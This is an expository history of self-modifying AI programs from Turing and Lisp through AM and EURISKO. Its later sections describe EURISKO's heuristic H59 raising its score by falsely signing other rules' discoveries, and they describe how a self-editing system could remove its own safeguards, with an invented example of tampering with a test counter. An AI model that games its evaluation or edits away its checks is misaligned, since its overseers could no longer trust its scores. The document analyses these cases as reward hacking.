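# Self-modifying reasoning systems from EURISKO to the Gödel machine

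## What a program needs in order to change itself

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. Some changes are slight, as when a game-playing program adjusts a few numbers after each game. Others alter the rules the program follows, and a few alter the part of the program that makes the changes. Researchers in artificial intelligence have been trying the deeper kinds since the 1980s. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote early in that decade, used heuristics (rules of thumb, each with a condition and an action) to change its heuristics. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Some agents introduced in 2025 and 2026 wrap a language model in ordinary program code and edit that code themselves.

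All of these systems depend on a program being able to change itself easily. They also share the difficulty that most changes to a working program make it worse.

### Code as data

A computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, and in the same form. Turing (1947) explained this to the London Mathematical Society in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, before any such machine was running in Britain. He described the planned Automatic Computing Engine, in which a string of 32 binary digits could stand for a number or an operation. The machine could therefore do arithmetic on an instruction, store the result, and run it as a new instruction.

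Turing used this to get out of a loop. The engine had no circuit for division, so to find 1/*a* it started from a guess *u* and repeatedly replaced it with *u* + *u*(1 − *au*). For *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the guesses run 0.2, 0.24, 0.2496, approaching 0.25, and the error term 1 − *au* is squared at every step. To end the loop, Turing had the machine compute a quantity that is 0 until the error falls below 2⁻³¹ and 1 from then on, and add it to the instruction at the fork. Adding 0 leaves the instruction unchanged, so the machine goes round again, while adding 1 turns it into a different instruction that leads out of the loop.

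That is literally self-modification, but nobody would call it learning, because the programmer had worked out both versions of the instruction beforehand. Later in the lecture, Turing imagined a machine that still did useful work after its instruction tables had modified themselves beyond recognition, like a pupil who has learnt from a master and added much more of his own. He said that people want a machine that learns from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far".

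In raw machine code, a program that edits an instruction has to work out what a row of binary digits stands for. The programming language Lisp, which John McCarthy began to develop in 1958, makes the job much easier. A Lisp program consists of lists in parentheses, and lists are also what Lisp programs work on. The first item in a list normally names an operation and the rest are the things it applies to, so that, in an example from McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, the formula x + 3y + z becomes (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). With one more line this becomes a function:

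```
(LAMBDA (X Y Z)
  (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z))
```

LAMBDA marks the expression as a function, and (X Y Z) names its inputs. Given 1, 2 and 5, it returns 1 + 6 + 5 = 12. To another Lisp program, though, the whole thing is just a list of three items, open to the same operations as a shopping list. One such operation is *subst*, which McCarthy, in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, defined in 1960: it puts a given expression in place of every occurrence of a symbol. Putting MAX where PLUS stood gives:

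```
(LAMBDA (X Y Z)
  (MAX X (TIMES 3 Y) Z))
```

This function returns the largest of its three terms, so 1, 2 and 5 now yield 6. The edit took one step, and the result is ready to run.

By his own account, McCarthy wrote *eval*, a Lisp function that computes the value of any Lisp expression, to show that Lisp was a neater way to describe computation than Turing's theoretical machines. He was not trying to build a language for self-modification. But *eval* required a notation for Lisp functions as Lisp data, and he devised one for the paper without expecting anyone to program in it. Then a colleague, S. R. Russell, noticed that *eval* could serve as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) and coded it by hand, and the notation stayed in use.

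Lisp's advantage over other languages was convenience. McCarthy (1980), in *LISP*, compared it with a rival, POP-2, which had everything Lisp had except the list form for programs. A POP-2 program could therefore produce another program only as a string of characters. Working with strings is clumsier but still possible, and the language-model agents of the 2020s edit their code as plain text. The list form also doesn't prevent bad edits. *Subst* can replace PLUS with 7, which leaves a well-formed list that computes nothing.

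### Numbers, rules and the rule-changer

What a program can become depends on which part of itself it can alter. The classic example of a program that alters only numbers is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Samuel gave it the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and a list of parameters he thought were related to winning, but not their correct signs or relative weights. The program tuned the weights by playing against a copy of itself that stayed fixed. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a program of this kind could play better than the person who wrote it.

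So tuning numbers can improve a program a great deal, but a weight only sets how much a feature of the position counts. If the list of features contains nothing about control of the centre of the board, changing the weights can't add it.

A program that can change its rules can arrive at behaviour that its author never listed. Suppose a checkers program contains the rule "when ahead in pieces, offer exchanges". An edit might add a condition, such as "and the opponent has no king", or replace the action with another. But the space of possible edits is far larger, and nearly all of them are useless. A misplaced symbol in a rule also usually does more damage than a slightly wrong weight.

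The procedure that edits the rules is also code. It might loosen a rule by dropping one of its conditions at random. A program with access to that procedure could alter it to drop the condition that has most often kept the rule from firing. This would affect the quality of the rules the program produces from then on, without directly changing any move on the board.

Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, reserves the term "true" recursive self-improvement for this last case. The initial learning algorithm has to be written in a universal programming language (one that can express any computation), with instructions that can modify the code itself in any computable way. Learning to adjust the settings of a fixed learning procedure, such as the mutation rate in a simulated evolution, does not qualify. The distinction is useful, though Schmidhuber is writing the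 history of his own work and the definition favours it. His earliest example is his 1987 diploma thesis, which applied genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by variation and selection, to itself to breed better methods of breeding programs, with further levels above that one.

Numbers can act as rules in a program. Turing's loop ended because the machine added 1 to something, which changed the course of the program. The weights of an artificial neural network are all numbers, yet Schmidhuber argues that they are the network's program because they determine everything it computes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, reports that a language model made small gains on mathematics problems by editing its own weights. The result awaits peer review, and the newsroom found no independent replication. Whether a change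 counts as tuning or rewriting depends on how much of the system's behaviour it can affect, whatever form the data takes.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) makes the best-known argument about where self-modification could lead, and it concerns the design of whole machines. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he did not try to guess.

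Instead of editing itself, Good's machine can build a successor that replaces it, and for most purposes the result is the same. Schmidhuber calls the argument informal and speculative and points out that Good had no concrete algorithm. The criticism is fair, because Good did not explain how the machine would represent the design it was improving or how it would establish that the new design was better before switching to it.

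### Four parts

Any concrete system has to settle those matters somehow, and four parts of it are worth separating.

The *self-model* is the part of a system's data that describes the system's own rules, code, resources or past performance. A program that can read its own source code has only a partial self-model, because the text of a routine does not record how often the routine runs, how often it has failed, or what the rest of the program relies on it to do. Treating code as data makes this text available without extra work, but the designer has to arrange for the program to have the other information.

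The *means of change* are the operations a system uses to modify itself. Samuel's program could adjust its weights, whereas *subst* can replace any symbol in any expression. A system may have a detailed self-model but weak means of change, or the reverse. For example, a program that flips random digits in its own memory has powerful means of change but no self-model.

The *acceptance test* determines whether a program keeps a self-modification. It may be a score, a rate of reward, a proof, a benchmark result, or something as crude as checking that the change does not crash the program.

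*Protected code* is the part of the system that its own modifications cannot reach. In Samuel's checkers program, it included the rules of the game and the procedure that adjusted the weights. Schmidhuber describes a general arrangement in which a surrounding framework keeps only "useful" self-modifications. The quotation marks are his, and in practice "useful" means whatever the framework measures.

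### An invented example: the library catalogue

A small made-up program shows the four parts at work. It is a library catalogue with 1,000 titles in alphabetical order, each with a shelf number. A routine named FIND looks up a title by scanning the list from the top, which takes about 500 comparisons on average. The program also keeps a record of the routine:

```
FIND
  purpose:  given a title, return its shelf number
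  code:     scan the list from the top
  cost:     about 500 comparisons per search
  history:  the last 200 titles searched for, with the answers
```

This record is the self-model. Whenever somebody looks up a title, the program runs whatever is in the "code" field, so changing the record changes the program as well as its description. In a real Lisp program, the "code" field would hold the routine itself, as a list.

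Every night a maintenance rule goes through the records. If one routine accounts for more than half of the comparisons, and a store of spare routines holds another with the same purpose, the rule proposes a swap. For FIND, the store holds a halving search, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the title, and repeats. It needs at most ten comparisons for 1,000 titles. The program changes itself with a single operation that writes the new routine into the "code" field and puts the old one aside.

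The program then runs an acceptance test, repeating the 200 searches in the history with both the old routine and the new one. It keeps the new routine if all 200 answers agree and the number of comparisons falls. Here the answers agree and the number of comparisons falls from about 100,000 to at most 2,000, so the program keeps the halving search.

The protected code consists of the test, the counter of comparisons, the history and the operation that restores the old routine. Without this protection, a maintenance rule that could make up its own edits could lower the count most easily by setting the counter to zero, or it could replace the test with one that always returns "yes". Even without planning, a process that tries edits and keeps whatever passes will end up with edits like these if they are available.

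Even with the protected code unchanged, a routine that only stored the 200 titles in the history and their shelf numbers, and returned nothing for any other title, could pass the test. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Testing on fresh titles each night would catch this particular trick.

Testing with fresh titles would not catch the next fault. A month later, a librarian adds fifty new books at the end of the list, out of alphabetical order. The halving search misses most of them because, unlike the old routine, it only works reliably on an ordered list. The list was in order on the night of the swap, so no test using titles from it would have exposed the problem. The self-model lacks a field for what each routine requires of the rest of the program. With such a field, the catalogue could have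 sorted the list after each addition or gone back to the slower old routine.

The swap changed a rule, whereas lowering the threshold in the maintenance rule from half of all comparisons to a third would only have tuned a number. The program could also rewrite the maintenance rule to propose swaps on other grounds, but this is much harder to test. One night's searches can't show whether the new maintenance rule is better. Somebody would have to compare the swaps it produces over weeks with those the old rule would have produced, and every early swap changes what is left for later ones to improve. Schmidhuber similarly argues that early self-modifications create the conditions for later ones, so a method that assigns credit to each change in isolation will misjudge them. A maintenance rule that can rewrite itself is also no longer part of the protected code, so a mistake in it can spoil every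 later change, including the one that would have fixed it.

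## EURISKO, a program whose heuristics worked on heuristics

EURISKO had hundreds of heuristics that could examine and rewrite one another, each with a record much like the one for FIND. The library catalogue had only one maintenance rule, which nothing else in the program could work on. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), the main account of the program, dates the idea to 1976 and describes years of poor results before the first successes. The project grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that discovered mathematical concepts but could not change its own heuristics.

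### AM's short definitions

AM was a doctoral project at Stanford. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number or of proof. Each concept was a record with some 25 fields for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank at first. AM also kept an agenda of small jobs, such as "find examples of set equality", each with the reasons for doing it. It took the job with the best reasons, looked up the heuristics that applied, and ran them. The heuristics filled in blank fields, added jobs to the agenda, and occasionally created a new concept.

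AM derived the concept of "same size" from set equality. It tested many pairs of sets for equality and found hardly any that were equal. When ten times as many things failed a test as passed it, one of AM's heuristics was to look for a weaker version of the test. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the edit that followed. AM's definition of equality was a short procedure that picked an element of the first set, checked that the second set contained it, removed it from both, and started again. If both sets ran out together, they were equal. AM deleted the check. The procedure now removed any element from each set, so both ran out together whenever they were the same size. This test was a step toward the concept of number.

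Other edits changed a single word. In slightly simplified Lisp, AM's definition of a set whose members are all sets was:

```
(LAMBDA (S)
  (AND (IS-SET S)
       (EVERY S IS-SET)))
```

Replacing IS-SET with IS-LIST, the kind of substitution McCarthy's *subst* performs, turns this code into the definition of a list of lists. AM treated the new code as the definition of a concept, made a record for it, and later searched for examples.

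*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) reports that AM defined several hundred concepts in its longest run, which lasted a couple of hours, and that about half of them were reasonable. AM reached the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It proved nothing, and mathematicians already knew these results, but the program had been given no knowledge of numbers.

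AM then got stuck and began to define things like the numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat first blamed a shortage of suitable heuristics. AM found the heuristics for a concept by looking at that concept and at more general ones. Pairs of primes had no heuristics of their own. AM had defined those pairs from primes, primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the union of sets, which was the first concept in that chain with any heuristics. So the program was doing number theory with heuristics about sets. When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, it soon got stuck in the same way.

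By 1983 Lenat had a second explanation, which mattered more for what came next. He believed AM had been exploring short Lisp expressions. Lisp draws heavily on the mathematics of functions, so common mathematical ideas take only a line or two of code, and a small change to one often gives another. He now thought AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built new definitions on old ones, the code grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes stopped producing anything useful.

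### Page-long rules

AM lacked heuristics for number theory, so Lenat tried to have it discover some. He made heuristics another subject for the program to explore by applying its existing heuristics to each other, but the results were repeatedly terrible.

An AM heuristic had two working fields, IF and THEN, and each field held a single block of Lisp code, often more than a page long. The editing operations were suited to pieces of about two lines. Changing a word in a two-line definition produces a different definition, but changing a word in a page of code usually breaks whatever depended on it. A mangled definition of a set might still define something, while a mangled heuristic mostly does nothing or does harm.

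The number of possible rules was also enormous. Lenat estimated that a typical AM heuristic had about 20 blanks to fill, with about 100 candidates for each. That makes 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, well-formed heuristics for elementary mathematics alone. Most would never fire, and nearly all the rest would do something irrelevant.

Lenat solved this by breaking up the lumps. Many rules, for example, ended by printing a message, so he created a field called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. He left out the details the commands had in common, since the field's definition could supply them. He did the same for one kind of test or action after another until IF and THEN had disappeared. Each heuristic's information was now spread over dozens of small fields, and the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. With code this short, the old editing operations began to produce valid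 heuristics.

Short code made an edit more likely to produce a meaningful rule, but not necessarily a useful one. With the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe, Lenat arranged AM's 243 heuristics in a tree 12 levels deep, from the most general to the most specific. They found that most of the specific rules did no better than the general ones above them, and cut the tree to fewer than 50 rules on four levels. For example, "smack a malfunctioning device" already covers "smack a noisy projector", unless the narrower rule adds a detail such as which side to hit. A program that makes new heuristics by narrowing old ones will therefore mostly produce redundant rules. Lenat suggested that a narrower rule could still be useful if it was better on some other measure, such as speed.

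### Units and slots

In EURISKO a record is a *unit* and each of its fields is a *slot*. Concepts had units, and so did heuristics. Here are a few slots from the unit for a weapon in a space-battle game, which EURISKO played in tournaments:

```
EnergyGun
  IsA:        OffensiveWeaponType, DefensiveWeaponType
  Worth:      100    (was 500)
  MyWorth:    400    (was 500)
  MyIsA:      EuriskoUnit
  MyCreator:  DLenat
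```

The slots without "My" describe energy guns, and those with it describe the unit itself, which is a piece of data inside a program. Lenat wanted to keep the two separate because a statement like "the size of ships is large" could mean that ships are big or that the unit representing them takes up a lot of memory.

Worth and MyWorth both run from 0 to 1000. The Worth of EnergyGun measured how useful energy guns are to a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 because, over many simulated battles, ships with enough armour proved immune to them. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO. It dropped to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons with little result. A unit could therefore describe a useless weapon and still be a good place to look for ideas, or the reverse.

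MyCreator held the name of the person who typed in the unit or, if EURISKO had made the unit, the heuristic that made it. A plain Creator slot in the energy gun's unit would instead have named the gun's inventor. A rule could use MyCreator to collect everything a particular heuristic had produced and look for a pattern. The "My" slots are the plainest part of EURISKO's self-model, and they cover several things missing from the catalogue's record for FIND.

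Lenat wrote EURISKO in RLL ("representation language language"), which he had built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris and called self-describing and self-modifying. Every kind of slot in EURISKO had its own unit describing how it behaved, whereas such languages ordinarily fix this in code that the programs written in them never touch. The unit for IsA, the slot that lists the classes a thing belongs to, recorded which entries were legal, that its inverse was the slot Examples, and that the system should always store its values. Because the unit named an inverse, putting SetOp in the IsA slot of SetUnion also put SetUnion in the Examples slot of SetOp. Changing "always" to "never" would have made the system work out class memberships afresh each time, saving a little memory but wasting a great deal of time. Editing these descriptions changed what the program did, as editing the "code" field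 in the catalogue did.

Since slots were units, EURISKO could add new ones. One heuristic looked for overcrowded slots, those with about three times the usual number of entries. While EURISKO was designing computer chips, the slot Parts began to fill with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. The program split it into Gates, DopedRegions and others, according to the form of the entries. In its work on mathematics, it created a slot for heuristics, ThenConjecture, holding the code that proposes a conjecture. It then added two more slots to record how often each heuristic had run that code and how often the code had ended in an error. These additions slightly extended the program's model of itself. Lenat puts the rate at about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics, and he came to think that a suitable set of slots mattered even more than new heuristics.

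### Agendas and the control loop

EURISKO kept a separate agenda for each topic, whereas AM had only one. It started with eight topics, including games and number theory. Lenat wanted the program to stay with a subject for a while, because a researcher who drops every topic as soon as it stops yielding results makes only shallow discoveries. When a heuristic proposed a task, the program followed links from the task's concept to more general concepts until it reached one or more topics, then added the task to their agendas. A task about palindromic numbers, for instance, went on the agendas for number theory and aesthetics. If an agenda grew to more than four times the average length, a rule recommended splitting it.

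EURISKO did all its work in three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it, and then reviewed the results. The outer loop selected a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of computer time. The middle loop selected a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop selected a heuristic to apply to the task.

In the middle loop, EURISKO first re-evaluated the task at the top of the agenda, because the reasons for doing it might no longer hold since a rule had put it there. If the task's rating was now lower than the next task's, the program put it back and re-evaluated the next one. Ratings rarely rose while a task waited, so the program didn't need to check the whole list.

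To execute the task, the program gathered the heuristics attached to the concept and its generalisations. It then put together a procedure suited to the circumstances for running them. For example, ranking the candidates was hardly worth the time when there were only a few. Each heuristic had a quick test, in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, and a more thorough one, in IfTrulyRelevant.

The post-mortem recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used. EURISKO usually put a failed task back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might help it succeed.

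Lenat stored this loop as a unit, with the three nested versions as specialisations of it. As a result, a user could ask EURISKO what the current function was for and how long it usually took. The program could also check whether its parts matched what their slots were supposed to hold. Heuristics that wrote new heuristics often produced ones whose quick test was slower than their thorough test, and the records let the program find and correct the mistake. Past running times also gave warning of endless loops that had no obvious cause in the code.

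### Rules that applied to themselves

EURISKO did not treat heuristics about heuristics as a separate class, which Lenat calls the most important decision in its design. In 1980 he had given the example of a heuristic to try making more specialised versions of anything that is useful only occasionally. The heuristic applies to mathematical operations such as composing two functions, which had given AM some of its biggest successes and failures. It also applies to heuristics with mixed records, including itself. For this to work, heuristics and mathematical operations need the same slots. For example, a rule that lowers the Worth of whatever has failed can work on anything with a Worth slot.

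EURISKO applied at least one heuristic, R26, to itself with good results, as Lenat describes. R26 looked for a pair of slots in which the normally less interesting one held the more interesting value, and made a new concept by moving that value to the other slot. Whether there is enough computer time to run a heuristic is seldom interesting, but it was for R26, which was very slow and set off a lot of further work. EURISKO therefore made a new version, R26′, whose test of potential relevance also required plenty of spare time. The Worth of R26′ rose while that of R26 fell, until EURISKO archived the original.

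Lenat had not separated rules that can operate on rules from the others, but he reports, with some regret for his philosophy, that EURISKO later defined them as a class. The program kept the class after finding that these rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. In hindsight, Lenat could see why. To test a new rule, the program may have to use it to create a dozen concepts and then test those as well. The rules in the new class still worked on both rules and ordinary concepts.

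### H12 and its useless variant

Lenat's fullest example of heuristics applied to a heuristic concerns one called H12. He does not explain what H12 did, but another EURISKO heuristic can stand in for it. When a concept has a recursive definition (one that refers to itself), this heuristic finds an example by taking the simplest case directly from the definition. Suppose the heuristic's quick test is "the task is to find examples AND the concept has a recursive definition".

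H12 had been used successfully many times. This triggered a second heuristic, which was to try generalising any operation with such a record. The second heuristic could apply to H12 because EURISKO treated heuristics as a kind of operation. EURISKO therefore added the task "find generalisations of H12" to its agenda and eventually reached it.

Several heuristics then generated possible ways to carry it out. One of them replaced AND, the main connective in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, with OR. EURISKO stored the new heuristic, H12′, as a separate unit alongside the original.

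As expected, H12′ passed its quick test far more often. In the stand-in, the quick test would now accept every task to find examples, even for concepts without a recursive definition, which have no simplest case to take. But the thorough test had not changed, and it rejected all the extra cases. The edit gained nothing, because H12′ was truly relevant no more often than H12 and its quick test took about as long as before.

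When the records showed this, EURISKO deleted H12′. It also wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

One failure is not enough to determine which of these rules is right. The third would rule out many edits, some of them probably good. EURISKO therefore gave each new rule only a certain chance of being followed and kept detailed records of its performance. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent.

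All of this depends on the self-model. If H12's conditions had been written somewhere within a page of Lisp, swapping one AND for an OR would have had unpredictable effects, and the program would have learned little from a failure. The slot's name showed what the edited code was for, so the lesson could be about quick relevance tests in general. The counts of how often H12′ passed each test showed where it had gone wrong.

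The self-model also had to mark which slots affected a heuristic's behaviour. Lenat reports that a surprising share of attempts to generalise a heuristic produced one that behaved just like the original. Rewriting a heuristic's English description, for instance, does not change what it does. Each unit therefore listed the slots that defined it, and one heuristic checked for generalisations that were not really different.

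Whether a change survived depended largely on the program's own records and Worth scores, and at least one heuristic, H59, raised its Worth by tampering with them.

### EURISKO edits its own code

H12 was a rule, written in a format that Lenat had designed to be edited. He also wanted EURISKO to work on the ordinary Lisp functions that made it run, and planned a unit for each of them and for every Lisp function they called. All the slots and two hundred of the most common Lisp functions had units, but only about half of EURISKO's own functions did.

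Two of the Lisp functions were EQ, which tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which tests whether they have the same contents. Two separately built copies of a shopping list are EQUAL but not EQ. EQ is faster because it does not need to compare their contents.

Nothing in the units for EQ and EQUAL connected the two functions. EURISKO ran both on examples and conjectured, correctly, that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested making EQUAL start with an EQ test, so that it could answer at once when both inputs were the same object. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. A bug in the version of Lisp in use had been slowing EQUAL down in this case, and it was soon fixed.

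EURISKO next went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Switching to EQUAL, the more general test, was mostly pointless, and switching to EQ mostly caused bugs, because a comparison that had matched two copies of a list no longer did. Lenat had chosen between the functions with some care when he wrote the program, so only a few of the changes were improvements.

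EURISKO also derived a new rule from the experience. It already had a general heuristic for replacing one function with a faster one that can often do the same job, and it narrowed this to a specific case: use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible, to save time. This is sound advice for Lisp programmers, but the rule includes no way to check whether the substitution is possible. EURISKO also found that NCONC, which joins two lists by altering the first, is faster than APPEND, which makes a copy. It then defined a class of functions that are fast but dangerous.

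EURISKO could also damage itself. It used the difference between the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL to derive Lisp's concept of an atom, an object with no parts. It could then overwrite data attached to atoms and wreck the environment it was running in, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

Another group of errors arose when EURISKO generalised a function by removing one of the conditions joined by AND. If the conditions are independent, removing one gives a looser test. But in Lisp the first condition sometimes makes the second safe to evaluate, for instance by checking that a position lies inside a grid before the program looks up what is there. Without the check, the lookup can fail. Lenat describes a case in chip design where it didn't fail, and the grid wrapped round so that its left and right edges became neighbours. EURISKO then produced a remarkably small design for a memory cell, which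 would work if built on a Möbius strip. Nothing in the code marks which use of AND is intended, but EURISKO eventually wrote a heuristic that distinguishes the two and recommends removing conditions only when they are independent.

Lenat concluded that EURISKO's automatic programming succeeded only when it modified functions that had been coded as units. A large program, he wrote, has thousands of parts in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", and almost any random change upsets it. In a unit, each piece of code was small and belonged to a known type. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, was always a series of calls that created units, usually by copying and changing an existing one, and took about ten seconds to run for each unit created. This information let EURISKO make sensible changes almost every time, which it could almost never do in a large unlabelled block of code.

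An example that Lenat uses to make a different point shows why it helps to record the purpose of each rule. A program for cleaning up chemical spills has three rules, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. The lime runs out, and someone proposes replacing "lime" with "lye" in all three rules. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only neutralises the acid. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms a solid that settles out, but lye doesn't. If the program stores the reason each rule uses lime, it can identify which rules are safe to edit.

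The evidence for Lenat's conclusion is thin. He does not count how many edits succeeded inside and outside units, and the functions that had units may already have been simpler. Units also made code both shorter and better described, so it is hard to tell which helped more. AM's definitions suggest that shortness alone can be enough when the language suits the subject.

Lenat had stored the control loop as a unit chiefly so that EURISKO could improve its own control code, but having a unit was not enough. He admits that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of how learning works. Another likely reason is that the loop ran every test, so a faulty change to it could disable the means of repair, as could a mistake in a catalogue rule that rewrites itself. H12′, by contrast, was a separate unit, and the loop that measured and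 deleted it kept working throughout.

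## The EURISKO heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

EURISKO could get rid of H12′ because it had accurate counts of how often the rule passed each of its tests. H59 got round the program's evaluation by making false entries in EURISKO's records. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its name as one of the discoverers. It was one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, and its own Worth soon reached 999 out of 1000. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see why the rule was so good when he examined it, and he understood only after monitoring it carefully.

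### How signing raises a score

EURISKO set the Worth of a heuristic using a record of what the heuristic had produced, which it kept as ordinary data in slots such as MyCreator. In the log of a run that Lenat (1981) started on 20 March 1981, a task to find examples of perfect squares consists of a rating of 825, a reason for doing it, and the credit "CreditTo H7".

Heuristics could write such entries themselves. H1, the rule for making specialised versions of things that are only occasionally useful, contained code that added a task to the agenda and credited H1. The credit was accurate because H1 had proposed the task, but the program relied on each rule to credit itself only for its own work.

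An invented example shows what happens when a rule signs for everything. Heuristics A, B and C find valuable conjectures, and a fourth, SIGN, finds none. All four start with a Worth of 500. Each time a valuable conjecture appears, every heuristic listed as a discoverer moves a tenth of the way from its present Worth to 1000. The first credit takes it from 500 to 550, and the next from 550 to 595. A finds a conjecture, and then SIGN runs:

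```
Conjecture-1
  Worth:        900
  Discoverers:  A           (before SIGN runs)
  Discoverers:  A, SIGN     (after SIGN runs)
```

Suppose A, B and C each go on to find 20 valuable conjectures. Each ends up with a Worth of about 939, while SIGN, which has its name on all 60, reaches 999. The arithmetic is correct, but the program would have found the same 60 conjectures without SIGN.

Splitting the credit doesn't solve the problem. If two discoverers each move only a twentieth of the way, SIGN still gets to 977, while A, B and C drop to 821. A better method would be to ignore the signatures, rerun the program without one heuristic, and count the conjectures. Removing A loses 20 conjectures (assuming the other heuristics don't find them instead), while removing SIGN loses none. But this takes a separate run for every heuristic, and EURISKO sometimes used days of computer time on a single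 topic.

A false score can also affect what the program does next. H1 rated each task it proposed by averaging its own Worth with the Worth of the concept involved. If SIGN did the same, its rise from 500 to 999 would lift the rating of a task about a concept with a Worth of 600 from 550 to about 800, ahead of a similar task from A. The rule that had chosen H12 for generalising could also have chosen H59, and a more general version of H59 might have taken credit for even more discoveries. Lenat doesn't report that this happened.

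### Why safeguards were hard to add

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add.

The obvious place for a check was PUT, the operation that stores a value in a slot, which could have refused to list a heuristic as a conjecture's discoverer unless that heuristic had created the conjecture. PUT already accepted a note on how a new value was justified, but Lenat describes the note as a way to judge the value's accuracy, not to decide who could write it. In RLL, the language underneath EURISKO, PUT also had its own unit. According to *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1981), a set of notes among Lenat's files, all of RLL's running Lisp code was compiled from descriptions held in units. A rule that edited PUT's unit could therefore have removed the check.

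EURISKO could have removed the safeguard by chance. One of its standard edits was to loosen a piece of code by deleting a condition, and a safeguard is a condition. If one of many such edits happened to delete the safeguard, rules like H59 could score well again.

Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't say what he put in it. Protecting only the code that calculates Worth would not have stopped H59, which changed only the inputs to that calculation. The protection also had to cover the record of which heuristic made each discovery, or the operation that writes to that record. The control loop could instead have recorded which heuristic was running when each conjecture appeared, but the loop was also a unit and would have needed the same protection.

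Any program that judges its parts by their past performance uses part of its self-model as evidence. If the program can modify that evidence, a part can raise its score without performing better. The library catalogue's counter of comparisons was evidence of this kind. EURISKO was more vulnerable to this problem because Lenat wanted its heuristics to work on everything in the program, and the records that helped them do so also determined their Worth.

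This kind of protection also limited EURISKO, which could no longer improve anything Lenat put in the protected level. He calls the level small, but does not say what EURISKO lost by it or whether anything like H59 appeared again.

### The rule that deleted itself

After H59, Lenat describes a bug he found even stranger. In what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO created a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The program eliminated that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

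This could happen without the rule mentioning itself, because a rule could pick out everything machine-made by its MyCreator slot, and the new rule was machine-made too. Lenat had expected something like this from a program whose heuristics worked on each other. In April 1981, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* gave the example of a rule to destroy any unit that required too many running statistics, and noted that the rule might eventually apply to itself.

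Lenat says the outcome was lucky, and simple arithmetic bears him out. If there had been 50 machine-made heuristics and EURISKO had deleted them in random order, the chance of this one being among the first five would have been one in ten. On average, about 24 others would have gone before it. (The figure of 50 is invented, and EURISKO may have had some reason to start with this rule.)

Protecting the scoring code would not have helped, because the rule didn't falsify anything. EURISKO routinely deleted bad heuristics, and this rule had a terrible criterion for choosing which ones to delete. The remedy is to keep copies of what the program deletes in a place where it can't delete them.

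### Whether H59 had a model of itself

To do what Lenat describes, H59 needed only a test for high Worth, its own name, and an instruction to write that name in a slot. The rest of the program turned the name into a score, so H59 could benefit without any information about how EURISKO calculated Worth.

Changing the score calculation to ignore authorship could have shown whether H59 chose its actions by predicting how they would affect it. A system that did so would have stopped signing conjectures or tried something else, whereas H59, as Lenat describes it, would have gone on signing them for no gain. Lenat reports no such experiment, so the only evidence that H59 modelled itself is its use of its own name.

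H59 could also have arisen by accident. Suppose an earlier rule listed itself as a discoverer of any conjecture that had high Worth and that the rule itself had proposed. Deleting the second condition gives H59. This is only a guess, because Lenat doesn't say what EURISKO made H59 from. Still, the program made edits like this all the time, and H1 shows that its heuristics could contain instructions to credit themselves. Most such edits would not have raised a rule's Worth, but the scoring system favoured the one that did, much as natural selection favours a useful chance mutation.

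So on the evidence Lenat gives, H59 is better described as a mutation that selection favoured. EURISKO as a whole had a fairly detailed self-model. H59 used very little of it, but succeeded only because the program treated that model as true.

The episode still counts as reward hacking, because signing raised H59's Worth without adding to the discoveries. The term applies even though H59 wasn't trying to get a reward. The library routine that stored 200 answers had no goals either, and it is a standard example of reward hacking.

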